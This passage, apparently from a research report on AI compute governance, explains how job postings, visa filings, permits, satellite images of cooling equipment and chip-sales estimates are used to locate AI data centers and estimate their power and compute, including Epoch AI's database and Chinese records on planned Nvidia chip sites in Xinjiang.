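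The report also said that each building could run up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s." Epoch AI has found that companies using this phrase usually mean individual chips, although an NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips. A rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so 50,000 racks, holding 3.6 million chips, would need 6 GW, five times the power of the whole campus. Fifty thousand chips would fill about 700 racks and draw 83 MW, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW for each building once networking, cooling and other loads are included. Eight buildings could then hold 400,000 chips, or about a million H100-equivalents.

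Crusoe planned to bring 206 MW online in 2025 in two buildings, or 103 MW each. Eight such buildings would total 824 MW, well short of Crusoe's 1.2 GW figure. Most likely, the smaller figure is IT power and the larger one is power for the whole facility. Construction Digest, a trade publication, gives 830 MW for the site's first two phases, which supports this reading.

The sources disagree about when the site would be finished. Raffetto (2025), in *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings*, reported that completion was expected in mid-2026, while Construction Digest gives December 2027 for the two phases. Builders, developers and journalists may mean different things by "complete," and some of the dates may be wrong. Supplier statements are therefore better evidence of a site's design than of its schedule.

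Builders publicize their work as well. Epoch AI used statements from the contractor Mortenson in its research on Meta's Hyperion campus. In China, public tenders can reveal what a data center's owner is buying.

### What a job posting can reveal

Job postings can reveal where a data center is being built even if the company bought the land under an unfamiliar name, because it is hard to hire electricians without telling them where they will work. A typical posting gives the town, trade and pay, and some also give a start date or the equipment the worker will install. A request for experience with liquid cooling is a sign of AI chips, because most older servers use air cooling.

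The type of job also shows roughly how far a project has progressed.

| Job | Usual stage | What the posting may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or site specialist | Site search | Country or region |
| Construction manager or electrician | Construction | Town, contractor and start date |
| Commissioning engineer, who tests new systems | Months before opening | Cooling and electrical equipment |
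| Data center technician | Shortly before opening and afterwards | Operator, server type and shifts |

A security clearance requirement in a job posting suggests a government customer. Amazon has advertised data center jobs in northern Virginia that require a top-secret clearance. These postings show that Amazon does classified work in the region, but not which of the region's hundreds of data centers is involved. An agency that wanted to hide a site completely could avoid advertising by recruiting people who already hold clearances.

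Job postings are most informative about places where technology companies used to hire few people. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research group of the job site Indeed, found that about 6 in 1,000 American postings were related to data centers, up from 2 in 1,000 in 2023. The ten largest technology companies accounted for 71% of these data center postings in 2026. In Columbus, Ohio; Jackson, Mississippi; and Reno, Nevada, these companies' share of all local postings rose from under 2% in mid-2025 to more than 10% a year later.

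An investigator could use a sudden rise like this to choose a region to search, but not to identify a site. Indeed's count included every posting that contained "data center" or a variant, even if the job only mentioned one. It also missed postings from builders that use other terms. Construction companies often call data centers "mission critical" facilities, a phrase in the job title of Galaxy's contact in Texas, so a search for both terms would find more postings.

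### When postings appear, and what they have exposed

Most job postings probably appear too late to give the first warning of a new site. Amazon announced its $10 billion investment in the Jackson area in January 2024, but large technology companies' share of postings there stayed below 2.5% until the end of 2025, about two years later. This is only a rough comparison, because the share includes companies besides Amazon and other kinds of jobs.

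In March 2010, Apple posted ten jobs within a few days for its data center in Maiden, North Carolina, as *Apple Ramping Up Hiring for North Carolina Data Center* (2010) reports. The site was already well known, but the postings suggested that construction was almost finished. They mostly described technical operations, so they didn't show whether Apple would use the building for the cloud services people expected.

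The Maiden postings also show how a location search can miss jobs. Apple had advertised ten other jobs over the previous two months that were probably for the same site, but it listed them in Charlotte and Hickory, the nearest cities. Someone searching only for "Maiden" would have missed those ten, which were half of the openings.

Jobs in planning and procurement can appear much earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic is building its first data center team outside the US* cites a Data Center Dynamics report that Anthropic was hiring data center contract specialists in London and Sydney, its first such team outside the United States. The London job covered large data center markets in several countries, including those around Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. The postings were good evidence that Anthropic wanted capacity in Europe and Australia, possibly before it had chosen any buildings.

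None of these postings revealed a previously unknown data center. The project at the former paper mill in Chillicothe, Ohio, was also already known, since its developer had presented it at a public meeting. Postings have been more useful for learning about a known project's size, progress or purpose than for finding a new one.

### Visa filings and contractors

Visa filings are less common than postings but can give a more exact location. An American employer that wants to hire a foreign professional on an H-1B visa must first send the Department of Labor a labor condition application. The employer must state the job title, wage, employment dates and place of work, which matters because the minimum wage depends on local pay. The department publishes the applications in spreadsheets every quarter.

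An investigator could search these spreadsheets for hardware or network engineers at unfamiliar addresses in small towns, then compare the addresses with land and permit records. Employers can't file more than six months before the job starts, so the data would give little warning of construction but might give some warning before a data center opens. An application doesn't prove that anyone got the visa or took the job.

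The larger problem is that most data center workers would never appear in H-1B filings. The visas are for jobs that normally require a degree, which excludes electricians and most technicians. Jobs that need a security clearance generally go to citizens, so the filings would be least useful for finding a secret government site.

Contractors do much of the hiring during construction. Crusoe expected about 5,000 construction jobs at Abilene, and its *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* explains that the company preferred local workers but had to bring in specialists from across the country. A contractor that recruits nationally has to tell people where the work is and how long it will last. Branches of the electricians' union also post calls for traveling workers, often with the contractor's name, the location and the weekly hours. Any of these postings may omit the owner's name,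 so an investigator should also search for the contractor.

Recruitment agencies make attribution harder. An agency may describe its client only as a "leading data center operator" and give the nearest large city as the location. Several agencies may also advertise the same job, which makes a project look larger than it is.

Many of the most informative jobs may never appear online. LVI Associates (2025) says that experienced project managers, commissioning engineers and design specialists often find work through referrals before a company posts the job. As a recruitment firm, LVI has a reason to exaggerate this, but there are public examples of informal hiring. Baxtel's *Data Center Operators are Hiring Laid-off Meta Platforms Workers* quotes a regional director at Aligned Data Centers who invited his former Meta colleagues to contact him directly.

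### How accurate job postings are

To measure how well job postings predict data center openings, someone would have to collect postings for many proposed sites, wait several years and count how many opened. They would also need a list of sites that opened without earlier postings. Indeed Hiring Lab did neither, so its figures show where companies are advertising but not how often a posting leads to a working data center. An investigator therefore has no sound basis for giving a numerical probability from postings alone.

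In *Are Online Job Postings Informative to Investors?* (2020), Gutiérrez, Lourie, Nekrasov and Shevlin found that companies whose postings increased tended to perform better afterwards, which suggests that postings contain information about a company's plans. But this finding is about whole companies and can't be applied directly to individual sites, because a company can grow as expected and still build its next data center in a different town.

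Some postings never lead to a hire. The recruitment software company Greenhouse estimated in 2024 that about one in five jobs on its platform were "ghost jobs," which employers advertised without filling. Some employers keep a posting open to collect applications for later, and a developer might advertise jobs to convince investors or local officials that its project is moving ahead.

Ten postings for one site are better evidence than one, but not ten times better, because all ten jobs will probably disappear if the developer loses its financing. Postings from different employers are more convincing because each employer would have to believe in the project enough to spend money on staff. They are especially convincing if an electrical contractor, a cooling supplier and an operator all need people in the same small town within a few months.

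A lack of job postings is weak evidence that a site is inactive. In a study of American employers, Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2013) found that about 42% of hires were at establishments that had reported no vacancies at the end of the previous month. Many of those employers probably opened and filled a job within the month, so some would have advertised only briefly. An investigator who checks job sites occasionally could miss those ads, as well as jobs filled through referrals.

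### Watching where AI researchers work

A project to develop advanced AI also needs researchers, who are much scarcer than electricians. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could check compliance with an international agreement to stop research on advanced AI. Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for inspectors to pay attention to many of them individually. His proposals include interviews with researchers, protected channels for whistleblowers, and financial intelligence that could detect hiring or the rental of AI chips.

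Public information about researchers could also help reveal a secret project. Researchers publish papers, speak at conferences and list their employers online, so a group of specialists who suddenly stopped doing so might have joined one. In the 1940s, physicists' disappearance from journals suggested such a project. But AI researchers also stop publishing for ordinary reasons. Some leave to start companies, and many AI companies restrict what their staff can publish.

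This could produce many false leads. Suppose there are 30,000 relevant researchers and 2% of them, or 600 people, leave each year for jobs they don't disclose. If a secret project hired 100 of them, five out of six leads would be wrong. Inspectors would do much better if they could see that dozens of the 600 had moved to the same city or received money from the same source, but that would require access to private records and could easily become abusive. Scher warns that governments could misuse such monitoring for political repression.

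At an early stage, a project's researchers may be easier to find than its computers. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett which found that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading AI models had required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Such a small system would leave no grid request or air permit, so interviews and whistleblowers might be the only way to learn about it. Testing ideas at full scale takes many more chips, which would make the project easier to detect through its power use.

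Watching the job market for missing researchers would reveal very little if AI systems did most of the research, because a secret project might then need only a few people with access to enough chips. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

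## Checking paper records against satellite images

Permits and job postings describe what a company intends to build, but companies often change their plans after filing. Researchers can compare these records with satellite images of what has been built to catch projects that have stalled or grown, and to estimate a site's power from equipment the owner never described in public. Epoch AI's database is the most detailed public attempt to do this. By late November 2026, it covered 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power.

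### How a site gets into the database

Epoch AI's search for new sites usually starts with text, including company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other organizations' databases. It already had the Abilene campus on an older list of its own, the data company Aterio had reported the Goodnight site, and The New York Times had written about Amazon's data centers in Mississippi.

Satellite images can help locate a data center when written sources name only the county. For the Mississippi sites, the researchers had read in a newspaper that some of the buildings were in Madison County, but they didn't have an address. Because they had only one county to search, they could look through images of it on Google Earth. They found a large area of freshly cleared land and zoomed in on several long buildings, which matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

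They also find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site. But both sites were close to a data center they already knew about, in an area where the industry was growing quickly.

The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because data centers can look like any other large industrial building. Commercial images are also expensive, at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Texas covers almost 700,000 square kilometers, so buying images of the whole state once would cost more than $10 million at the lowest price. Images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are free and frequent, but each pixel is ten meters across. At that resolution, an analyst can notice cleared land and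 new roofs but can't tell a data center from a warehouse.

When a search of published images fails, Epoch AI uses AI tools to look for documents, and often finds a more exact address in a permit. It then buys images sharp enough to show the equipment. A modern AI data center has cooling units with fans around the buildings or on the roof, rows of backup generators alongside, and a substation nearby. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

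### From fans to megawatts

In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, says the team often has little direct information about a site's power, so it estimates power from the cooling equipment. This works because nearly all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat. The team then uses the power figure to estimate compute and cost.

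To build its model, Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and measured how the heat that a unit can remove depends on its type, its size and its fans. An analyst identifies the type of unit in the image, counts the units and fans, and calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system also has to remove. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Suppose an image shows 100 cooling units that can each remove 1.5 MW of heat, and the overhead is 1.1. The site would then have about 136 MW of IT power, or 191 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.4.

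Estimating a data center's compute from its power requires knowing the type of chip, which satellite images don't show. Owners sometimes disclose it, and when they don't, the researchers infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For example, they assume that a Google site that opened in early 2026 uses a mix of Google's two latest chips.

Land and company records that connect a shell company to its parent also help analysts estimate a site's compute, because compute per megawatt can differ between owners. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has 1,037 MW of IT power and about 818,000 H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2, the newer Memphis-area site of xAI (now SpaceXAI), has 946 MW and about 1.1 million. An analyst who mistook the Amazon site for one of xAI's and applied Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power would overstate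 its compute by about half.

### How large the errors are

The cooling estimate is uncertain because an analyst can count fans but can't see how fast they turn. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. Epoch AI reports much smaller errors in practice. Where it had another estimate to compare with, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate.

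But the researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data, which reduced the largest error. The range therefore shows how well the model fits known cases, and the model's errors on a new site could be larger. A more useful figure, from a further analysis, is that 80% of the IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate for a site is 100 MW, there is an 80% chance that the true value is between about 71 and 140 MW.

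Google's data center in Omaha is one of the best checks of the model. The researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The site's permit lists 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to 211.7 MW, less than 1% higher.

Agreement this close is impressive, but it must be partly luck, given the uncertainty about fan speeds. The comparison also checks only the cooling capacity. If Google's peak PUE is 1.2, the IT power could range from about 175 to 210 MW, since cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power. Epoch AI estimates that data centers use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so neither the fans nor the permit would show how much electricity the site uses in a typical month.

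Epoch AI used more sources to estimate the power of Stargate's Abilene campus. It had six estimates of total power, some from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building. The researchers chose 147 MW, which they considered the most trustworthy and consistent with the other evidence. Eight such buildings would use 1,176 MW, close to the 1.2 GW that Crusoe has given for the campus.

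Six estimates are better than one, but these six are probably not all independent. Crusoe's impact report gave both the site's power and its number of chips, so estimates based on either figure rely on the company's description of its own project. The cooling estimate is more valuable here because it comes from counting the chillers installed at the site, which doesn't depend on what Crusoe reported.

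It is harder to tell when a building starts running. When the database launched in November 2025, Epoch AI said Abilene's first two buildings were likely fully operational in a September 26 image. But its June 2026 table gives the site about 130,000 H100-equivalents on that date and 250,000 only from December 24. Epoch AI had apparently decided that the second building opened up to three months later than it first thought. It now expects its opening dates to be right 80% of the time to within three months for the largest sites and six months for others.

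The worst published error came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat for their size, and their model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW. They realized that this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned what the units were. The June table gives Fairwater's first phase 450,000 H100-equivalents. Microsoft's similar site near Atlanta has 636 MW of IT power for 769,000, so the Wisconsin building probably needs about 370 MW for IT, or 450 to 520 MW in total. The original estimate was therefore around three or four times too high.

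An analyst could easily miss a similar mistake at a smaller site, where the wrong estimate might still look plausible. A permit that gives the type of cooling would prevent the mistake. So would a permit that lists far fewer generators than the estimate implies, at least if the owner installs full backup power.

Some data centers show too little equipment in satellite images for the model to work. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips, and Epoch AI excludes their cooling systems from its model. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building, but for now researchers need other evidence for these sites, such as permits or company statements.

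In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking compute, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they use. Results since then partly answer the objection about power but not the one about chips, since Epoch AI still gets the chip type from sales data and company statements.

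### Announcements and permits compared with images

Images can also show whether a company's public schedule is realistic. A Federation of American Scientists study tested this at a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not an independent review of that project, but its comparison with announcements and permits doesn't depend on Epoch AI's models.

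Khazna, a large data center builder in the Middle East, announced the 100 MW Ajman project on October 15, 2024, and said it had already broken ground. Satellite images confirm this. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image from a month later shows that the line was the start of a road. An image from May 2024 already shows storage units and two fenced construction yards.

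The next announcement was less reliable. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the building's "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and builders were still laying what appears to be concrete in May and June. If the steel structures are the thin metal supports visible in later images, they were only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the term, but it is hard to think of a meaning that would fit a site with unfinished foundations.

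Khazna also pushed back its planned opening date. It first said the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, but in the April update it expected to complete only the "initial project phase" by December 2026. Data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so an investigator could have doubted the first date without an image. The images confirmed that doubt and showed that the second date was more realistic.

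The images of Colossus did not match its permits. They showed 35 turbines there in early 2025, which the study calls a clear violation, although the county had treated temporary turbines as exempt. The images established how many turbines there were but did not settle whether they were legal.

Campaigners hired the aircraft that took the photographs because they already suspected a problem. The author argues that a satellite could have counted the turbines too. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12 turbines, fewer than the permitted 15, so images can also support a company's claim that it is following the rules. An ordinary image doesn't show whether a turbine is running, but a thermal image can. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched a satellite whose thermal images have pixels as small as 3.5 meters.

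The study also used the site's substations to estimate its power. A map published by the Memphis utility showed an existing 8 MW substation and the location of a planned 150 MW one. The images show a third substation about the same size as the planned one, so the author inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility had already announced that xAI would receive another 150 MW, so the inference only checked the method against a known figure. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, around a published capacity of 300 MW. For this site, the utility's documents were much more precise than the cooling equipment.

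Epoch AI's forecasts are another test of paper records, because they rely partly on schedules in permit applications. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater's first phase in Wisconsin to open in March 2026. The June table shows nothing running there on January 28 and the whole phase running on April 16, so the forecast was right or nearly right.

The forecasts for very large sites were less accurate. Epoch AI expected five data centers to reach 1 GW of total power by July 2026. The late November figures for IT power suggest that three had done so: New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene. Microsoft's site near Atlanta, which Epoch AI had called a borderline case, would have at most about 890 MW of total power, even with a peak PUE of 1.4.

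The fifth was Meta's Prometheus, where the estimates seem to have changed. 404 Media, citing Epoch AI, gave its power as 691 MW in November 2025. In the June 2026 table, Prometheus was the largest data center in the world, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. But by late November it was not among the top five for compute, so Epoch AI's estimate for it must have been below the fifth-placed site's 637,000. Meta is very unlikely to have removed that many chips. Prometheus is spread over tents, rented space and Meta's own buildings, so the researchers may have reassigned some of these to other sites, or lowered their estimate after getting better evidence. Anyone who uses the database should therefore note the date of each figure.

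### How much of the world's AI compute the database covers

Epoch AI calculates its coverage by comparing the computing power it has found with chip sales. By the end of March 2026, it had found 5.2 million H100-equivalents. It compared this with the 20.2 million it estimated chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, because it assumed that a chip goes into use about three months after its sale. Coverage was 5.2 ÷ 20.2, or 26%.

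The estimate has since risen.

| Date | Sites in the database | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 15% |
| July 2026 | More than 60 | 27% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | About 96 | 46% |

The July figure comes from Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, and the September one from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes an older list of more than 500 systems from public sources and estimates that they make up 10% to 20% of existing capacity. That is similar to the coverage of the first version of the database, so a list can have many more entries without covering more of the compute.

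The jump from 27% to 44% in about two months is surprising. The database gained around 25 sites, but most were probably smaller than the existing ones, since the researchers look for the largest sites first. Some known sites also opened new buildings, but the jump may partly be due to a change in how the figure was calculated. The July figure could also have been a few months old, because it is almost the same as the March figure.

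Epoch AI has to keep adding compute to its database to maintain its coverage, because the total grows so quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or roughly 10% a month. At that rate, if Epoch AI stopped adding compute, its coverage would fall from 46% to about 14% within a year.

The sales total is itself an estimate, because most chipmakers don't publish how many chips they have sold. For Nvidia, the largest, Epoch AI starts with the revenue from AI computing that the company reports every quarter. It divides this among the types of chip, mostly using what executives have told investors, then divides each amount by an estimated average price:

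number of chips = AI computing revenue × that chip's share ÷ average price

Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from AI computing in the year to January 2025. If the H100 and the similar H200 brought in 80% of this at an average of $28,200 each, Nvidia sold about 2.9 million of them. Epoch AI considers prices from $25,000 to $32,000 plausible for 2024, which would put the total between 2.6 and 3.3 million.

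Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next generation outside China. These figures allow a check on the whole method. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million for the first, which is a little too high, and 2.54 million for the second, which is about 15% too low. That is good for a model based on revenue and reported prices. The error for the newer chips matters more for coverage because each one does much more computing.

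The evidence for other companies is weaker. Google designs its own chips and buys them through Broadcom. Epoch AI therefore estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's earnings reports, and the price of a chip from its production cost. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines estimates from outside analysts.

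Epoch AI bases its number for Amazon mainly on a figure the company disclosed, but supplements it with information about Amazon's large data centers. The site count and the sales estimate are therefore not fully independent. If the researchers overestimated the chips at an Amazon site, the error could raise both numbers, which would hide part of it.

The coverage estimate also depends on the three-month delay between a chip's sale and its first use. If the delay were six months, the chips in operation at the end of March would have been those sold by September 2025. At Emberson's growth rate, that would be about 15 million H100-equivalents, and coverage would be 35% instead of 26%. With no delay, coverage would be about 19%. Some older chips have also stopped working or sit unused, so even a thorough site search couldn't find them.

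The estimate for each site can be wrong by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5. These errors partly cancel over 96 sites if they are independent, but a wrong assumption about which chips Google uses would shift the estimates for all of Google's sites in the same direction. The June table also has an entry called "TEST for cooling quantities" with the same figures as Google's Omaha site. If the March total included this entry, it was about 1% too high.

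These uncertainties explain the wide interval around the December estimate, from 30% to 79%. The compute missing from the database would be about a quarter of what it contains if the true figure were 79%, and more than twice what it contains if the figure were 30%.

The database is missing roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, by an estimate based on power use. Four of the largest data centers average about 1.08 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power. At that ratio, the 15.1 GW in the database would be about 16 million. If that is 46% of the world's total, the total is about 35 million. (Extending the 2025 sales total at Emberson's growth rate gives about 45 million.) If the missing sites had 100 MW of IT power each, there would be almost 200 of them.

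The database leaves out older and smaller sites, and many of the others it misses are probably outside the United States, where Epoch AI started looking later. At least 36 of the 96 listed sites are in five American states. To balance this, Epoch AI now accepts smaller sites abroad, and in November 2026 it published a report on Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. It believes that few unknown data centers are larger than the biggest ones on its list, but says it may have missed a large one abroad.

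Epoch AI had found data centers accounting for about 15% of AI compute, and the other 85% was missing from the database. These two shares are easy to confuse. Jacobs reported in 2025 that a hidden group of data centers accounted for about 15% of AI compute, when that was the share Epoch AI had found.

### Estimating missing sites from two lists

Chip sales give an estimate of missing compute but not of missing sites. Ecologists have a method for a similar problem. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch and mark some, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks. An investigator could do the same with two lists of data centers:

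total sites ≈ (sites on list A × sites on list B) ÷ sites on both lists

Suppose a search of air permits finds 60 AI data centers and a separate search of satellite images finds 50, with 30 on both lists. The image search found half of the 60 sites found through permits. If it also found about half of the other sites, its 50 are about half of the total, which would be about 100. The two lists contain 80 different sites, so both searches would have missed about 20.

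The estimate depends heavily on matching the lists correctly. The Abilene campus appears as Longhorn in the Texas permit files and as Stargate in the news, so an investigator might count it twice. If the investigator missed five of the 30 matches, the estimate would rise from 100 to 120.

A larger problem is the method's assumption that finding a site in one search doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. This is usually false for data centers, because large sites are easier to find in every kind of record. Suppose there are 140 sites, 60 large and 80 small, and each search finds 80% of the large ones but only 10% of the small ones.

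| | Large sites | Small sites | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| On list A | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| On list B | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| On both lists | 38.4 | 0.8 | 39.2 |

The formula gives 56 × 56 ÷ 39.2, or 80 sites. The investigator would have found about 73 different sites and would conclude that only seven were missing, when 67 were. The estimate is close to the number of large sites because those sites make up nearly all of the overlap.

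Real lists also share sources. The researchers used the older list of supercomputers to find sites for Epoch AI's database, including Abilene. The overlap between the two would be high for that reason alone, so the formula would give too low a total.

The permit searches by Business Insider and Kadoa may have a similar problem. If Business Insider's 56 Equinix sites were all among Kadoa's 57, the formula would give a total of 57, and an investigator would think the search was complete. But by Equinix's count, about 22 data centers would be missing from both lists.

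The estimate leaves out sites that had no chance of appearing on either list. In the first example, the formula gave 100 sites. If a government had also built 40 in existing military buildings, without public permits or visible cooling equipment, both lists and their overlap would be the same, so the estimate would still be 100 when the true number was 140. A third or fourth list would help only if it had some chance of including such sites.

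The comparison with chip sales is better in this respect because it can include chips at sites nobody has found. If a secret site used chips that Nvidia had sold and reported, they would be part of the world's total, and the site would lower Epoch AI's true coverage. But chips that a government made in secret would be missing from that total. Even a site with a million H100-equivalents, about the size of Abilene, would be only 2% or 3% of the total, far too little to notice in a coverage estimate that could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.

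## What public records reveal about data centers in China

Epoch AI says it may have missed large data centers abroad, and China is an obvious place to look. *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, cites SemiAnalysis figures of about 24 GW of data centers operating in China and 56 GW in the United States. Another 50 GW in China is under construction or announced.

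That last figure combines sites under construction with sites that are only planned. The difference is especially important in China, where American export controls limit the supply of advanced chips. A Chinese data center can be approved but never built, built but not equipped with chips, or equipped but not yet operating. Most Chinese records cover only approval and construction.

### Chinese counterparts to permits and dockets

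Chinese data center developers must submit documents to local authorities, which publish some of them. These records don't include county deeds or utility commission dockets, because the state or rural collectives own the land and state companies run the grid.

| Chinese record | Closest American record | What it can reveal | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment filing or approval | Rezoning application | Company, location, planned size and cost | Approved |
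| Energy-saving review | Utility load study | Expected electricity use | Approved |
| Environmental assessment | Air or water permit | Substation, generators, site layout | Approved |
| Completion filing | Occupancy certificate | Date the building was finished | Built |
| Tender and award notice | Supplier's contract | Equipment, quantity, price, winning bidder | Ordered, not necessarily installed |
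| Company registration | State company registry | Shareholders and legal representative | None |

A company that builds a data center with its own money normally only has to file its plans with the local development authority. Filing costs little, so it shows interest in a site but not commitment, like a grid connection request in Texas.

The energy-saving review is more demanding. The 2023 national rules excused projects from preparing an energy report if they would use less than 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and less than 1,000 tons of coal equivalent a year. That much electricity would supply an average of 570 kilowatts, or about 300 H100s, so almost any AI data center would exceed the limit. Where an authority publishes its decision, an investigator can divide the site's expected annual electricity use by 8,760 hours to find its average power draw. For example, a billion kilowatt-hours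 a year is an average of 114 MW.

Tenders are better evidence that a company intends to equip a building, because they can specify the number and type of servers. China's state-owned companies, including the telephone carriers that build many data centers, generally have to put large projects out to public tender. Private companies such as ByteDance can buy equipment without a tender.

A company's owners can be easier to trace in China than in the United States. China's national company register lists the shareholders of ordinary limited companies, while a Delaware LLC doesn't have to name its owners in the state's public records.

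Governments also publish plans that show where they want computing power. In June 2026, Chongqing's municipal government released *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), a plan to make the city a computing hub. It supports a cluster of at least 10,000 chips at a "Chongqing (Xinjiang)" base, more than a thousand miles from the city. The plan could help an investigator choose a region to search, but it is weaker evidence than a company's filing.

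### The plans for Nvidia chips in Xinjiang

The best-known investigation to use these records, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips to fulfil its AI* (July 2025), analyzed investment approvals, tender documents and company filings for data centers in China's western deserts. The companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that can't be sold to China without a US license. Washington hadn't granted any licenses, and the documents didn't show how the companies would get the chips.

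The documents covered 39 projects in Xinjiang and Qinghai. About 70% of the computing capacity, or some 80,500 H100s and H200s, was planned for one state-owned compound in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. That many chips would need about 150 MW. The energy company Nyocor planned a smaller project of 625 servers with eight chips each, starting with 250 servers.

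Surprisingly, the companies told the authorities, in documents that foreigners could read, that they intended to use restricted chips. American export law doesn't bind a Chinese local government, so the companies may have seen little reason to hide their plans. But when Bloomberg asked eight operators in Yiwu for interviews, all of them ignored the request, refused, or agreed and then canceled.

Nvidia replied that online inquiries for chips do not amount to a working data center and that smuggled products don't suit large, efficient installations, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Bloomberg had also found that local authorities had approved the projects and that construction had begun in Yiwu, but Nvidia was right that none of this showed that the buildings contained its chips. Bloomberg reported no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 of them or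 could do so.

American officials also doubted that anyone could smuggle so many chips to one place, and two senior Biden administration officials put the number of restricted chips in China at around 25,000. That figure now looks far too low, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a later estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. China therefore probably had enough chips for the Xinjiang projects, but the estimate doesn't show where they went.

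### What has been built in Xinjiang since

Chinese newspapers have since published figures for Yiwu that separate planned from operating capacity. *Xinjiang Daily* reported in early 2026 that builders had completed a 35,000-square-meter computing center with a planned capacity of more than 60,000P. By the end of January, 17 computing companies had moved into the surrounding zone. They had 7,500P in use and were still networking another 14,500P.

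P stands for petaflops, or 10^15 calculations per second, but Chinese sources often omit the precision of the calculations. An H100 can do about 1P in 16-bit arithmetic and 2P in 8-bit. The planned 60,000P could therefore equal about 60,000 H100s if measured in 16-bit, or about 30,000 if measured in 8-bit.

The building is probably large enough for either. At the power density of the Abilene campus, 35,000 square meters of floor space could hold about 113 MW, enough for about 59,000 H100s. The reported area may be only the building's footprint, in which case extra floors could hold more. If the building is large enough, the project was short of installed and connected equipment rather than space.

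In April 2026, *以绿电驱动算力 以算力消纳绿电* (赵, 黄 and 姚, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Guangming Daily*, reported that Yiwu had 21,000P in operation. This is close to the total of the two January figures, so the companies had probably finished networking most of the equipment. The 21,000P equals 10,600 to 21,000 H100-equivalents, or 13% to 26% of what the Nvidia chips in Bloomberg's documents would have provided.

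It is also unclear whether the operating chips are Nvidia's. Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) describes hundreds of servers running in a 200-square-meter room at the Yiwu cluster but doesn't identify their chips. It adds that data centers in the northwest now use Huawei and other Chinese chips at scale. Beijing has also told domestic technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. A company that planned an Nvidia data center in 2025 may have since installed other chips instead.

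Even working equipment may have few users at first. A local official told Xinhua that the situation was "something like machines 'waiting for' people," because the servers had arrived before the staff to run and market them. But he also said three clients were competing for one company's computing power.

The planned figures elsewhere are also much larger than what exists.

| Place | Approved or planned | Latest stage reported | Share of plan |
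|---|---|---|---|
| Yiwu County, Xinjiang | 60,000P | 21,000P operating | 35% |
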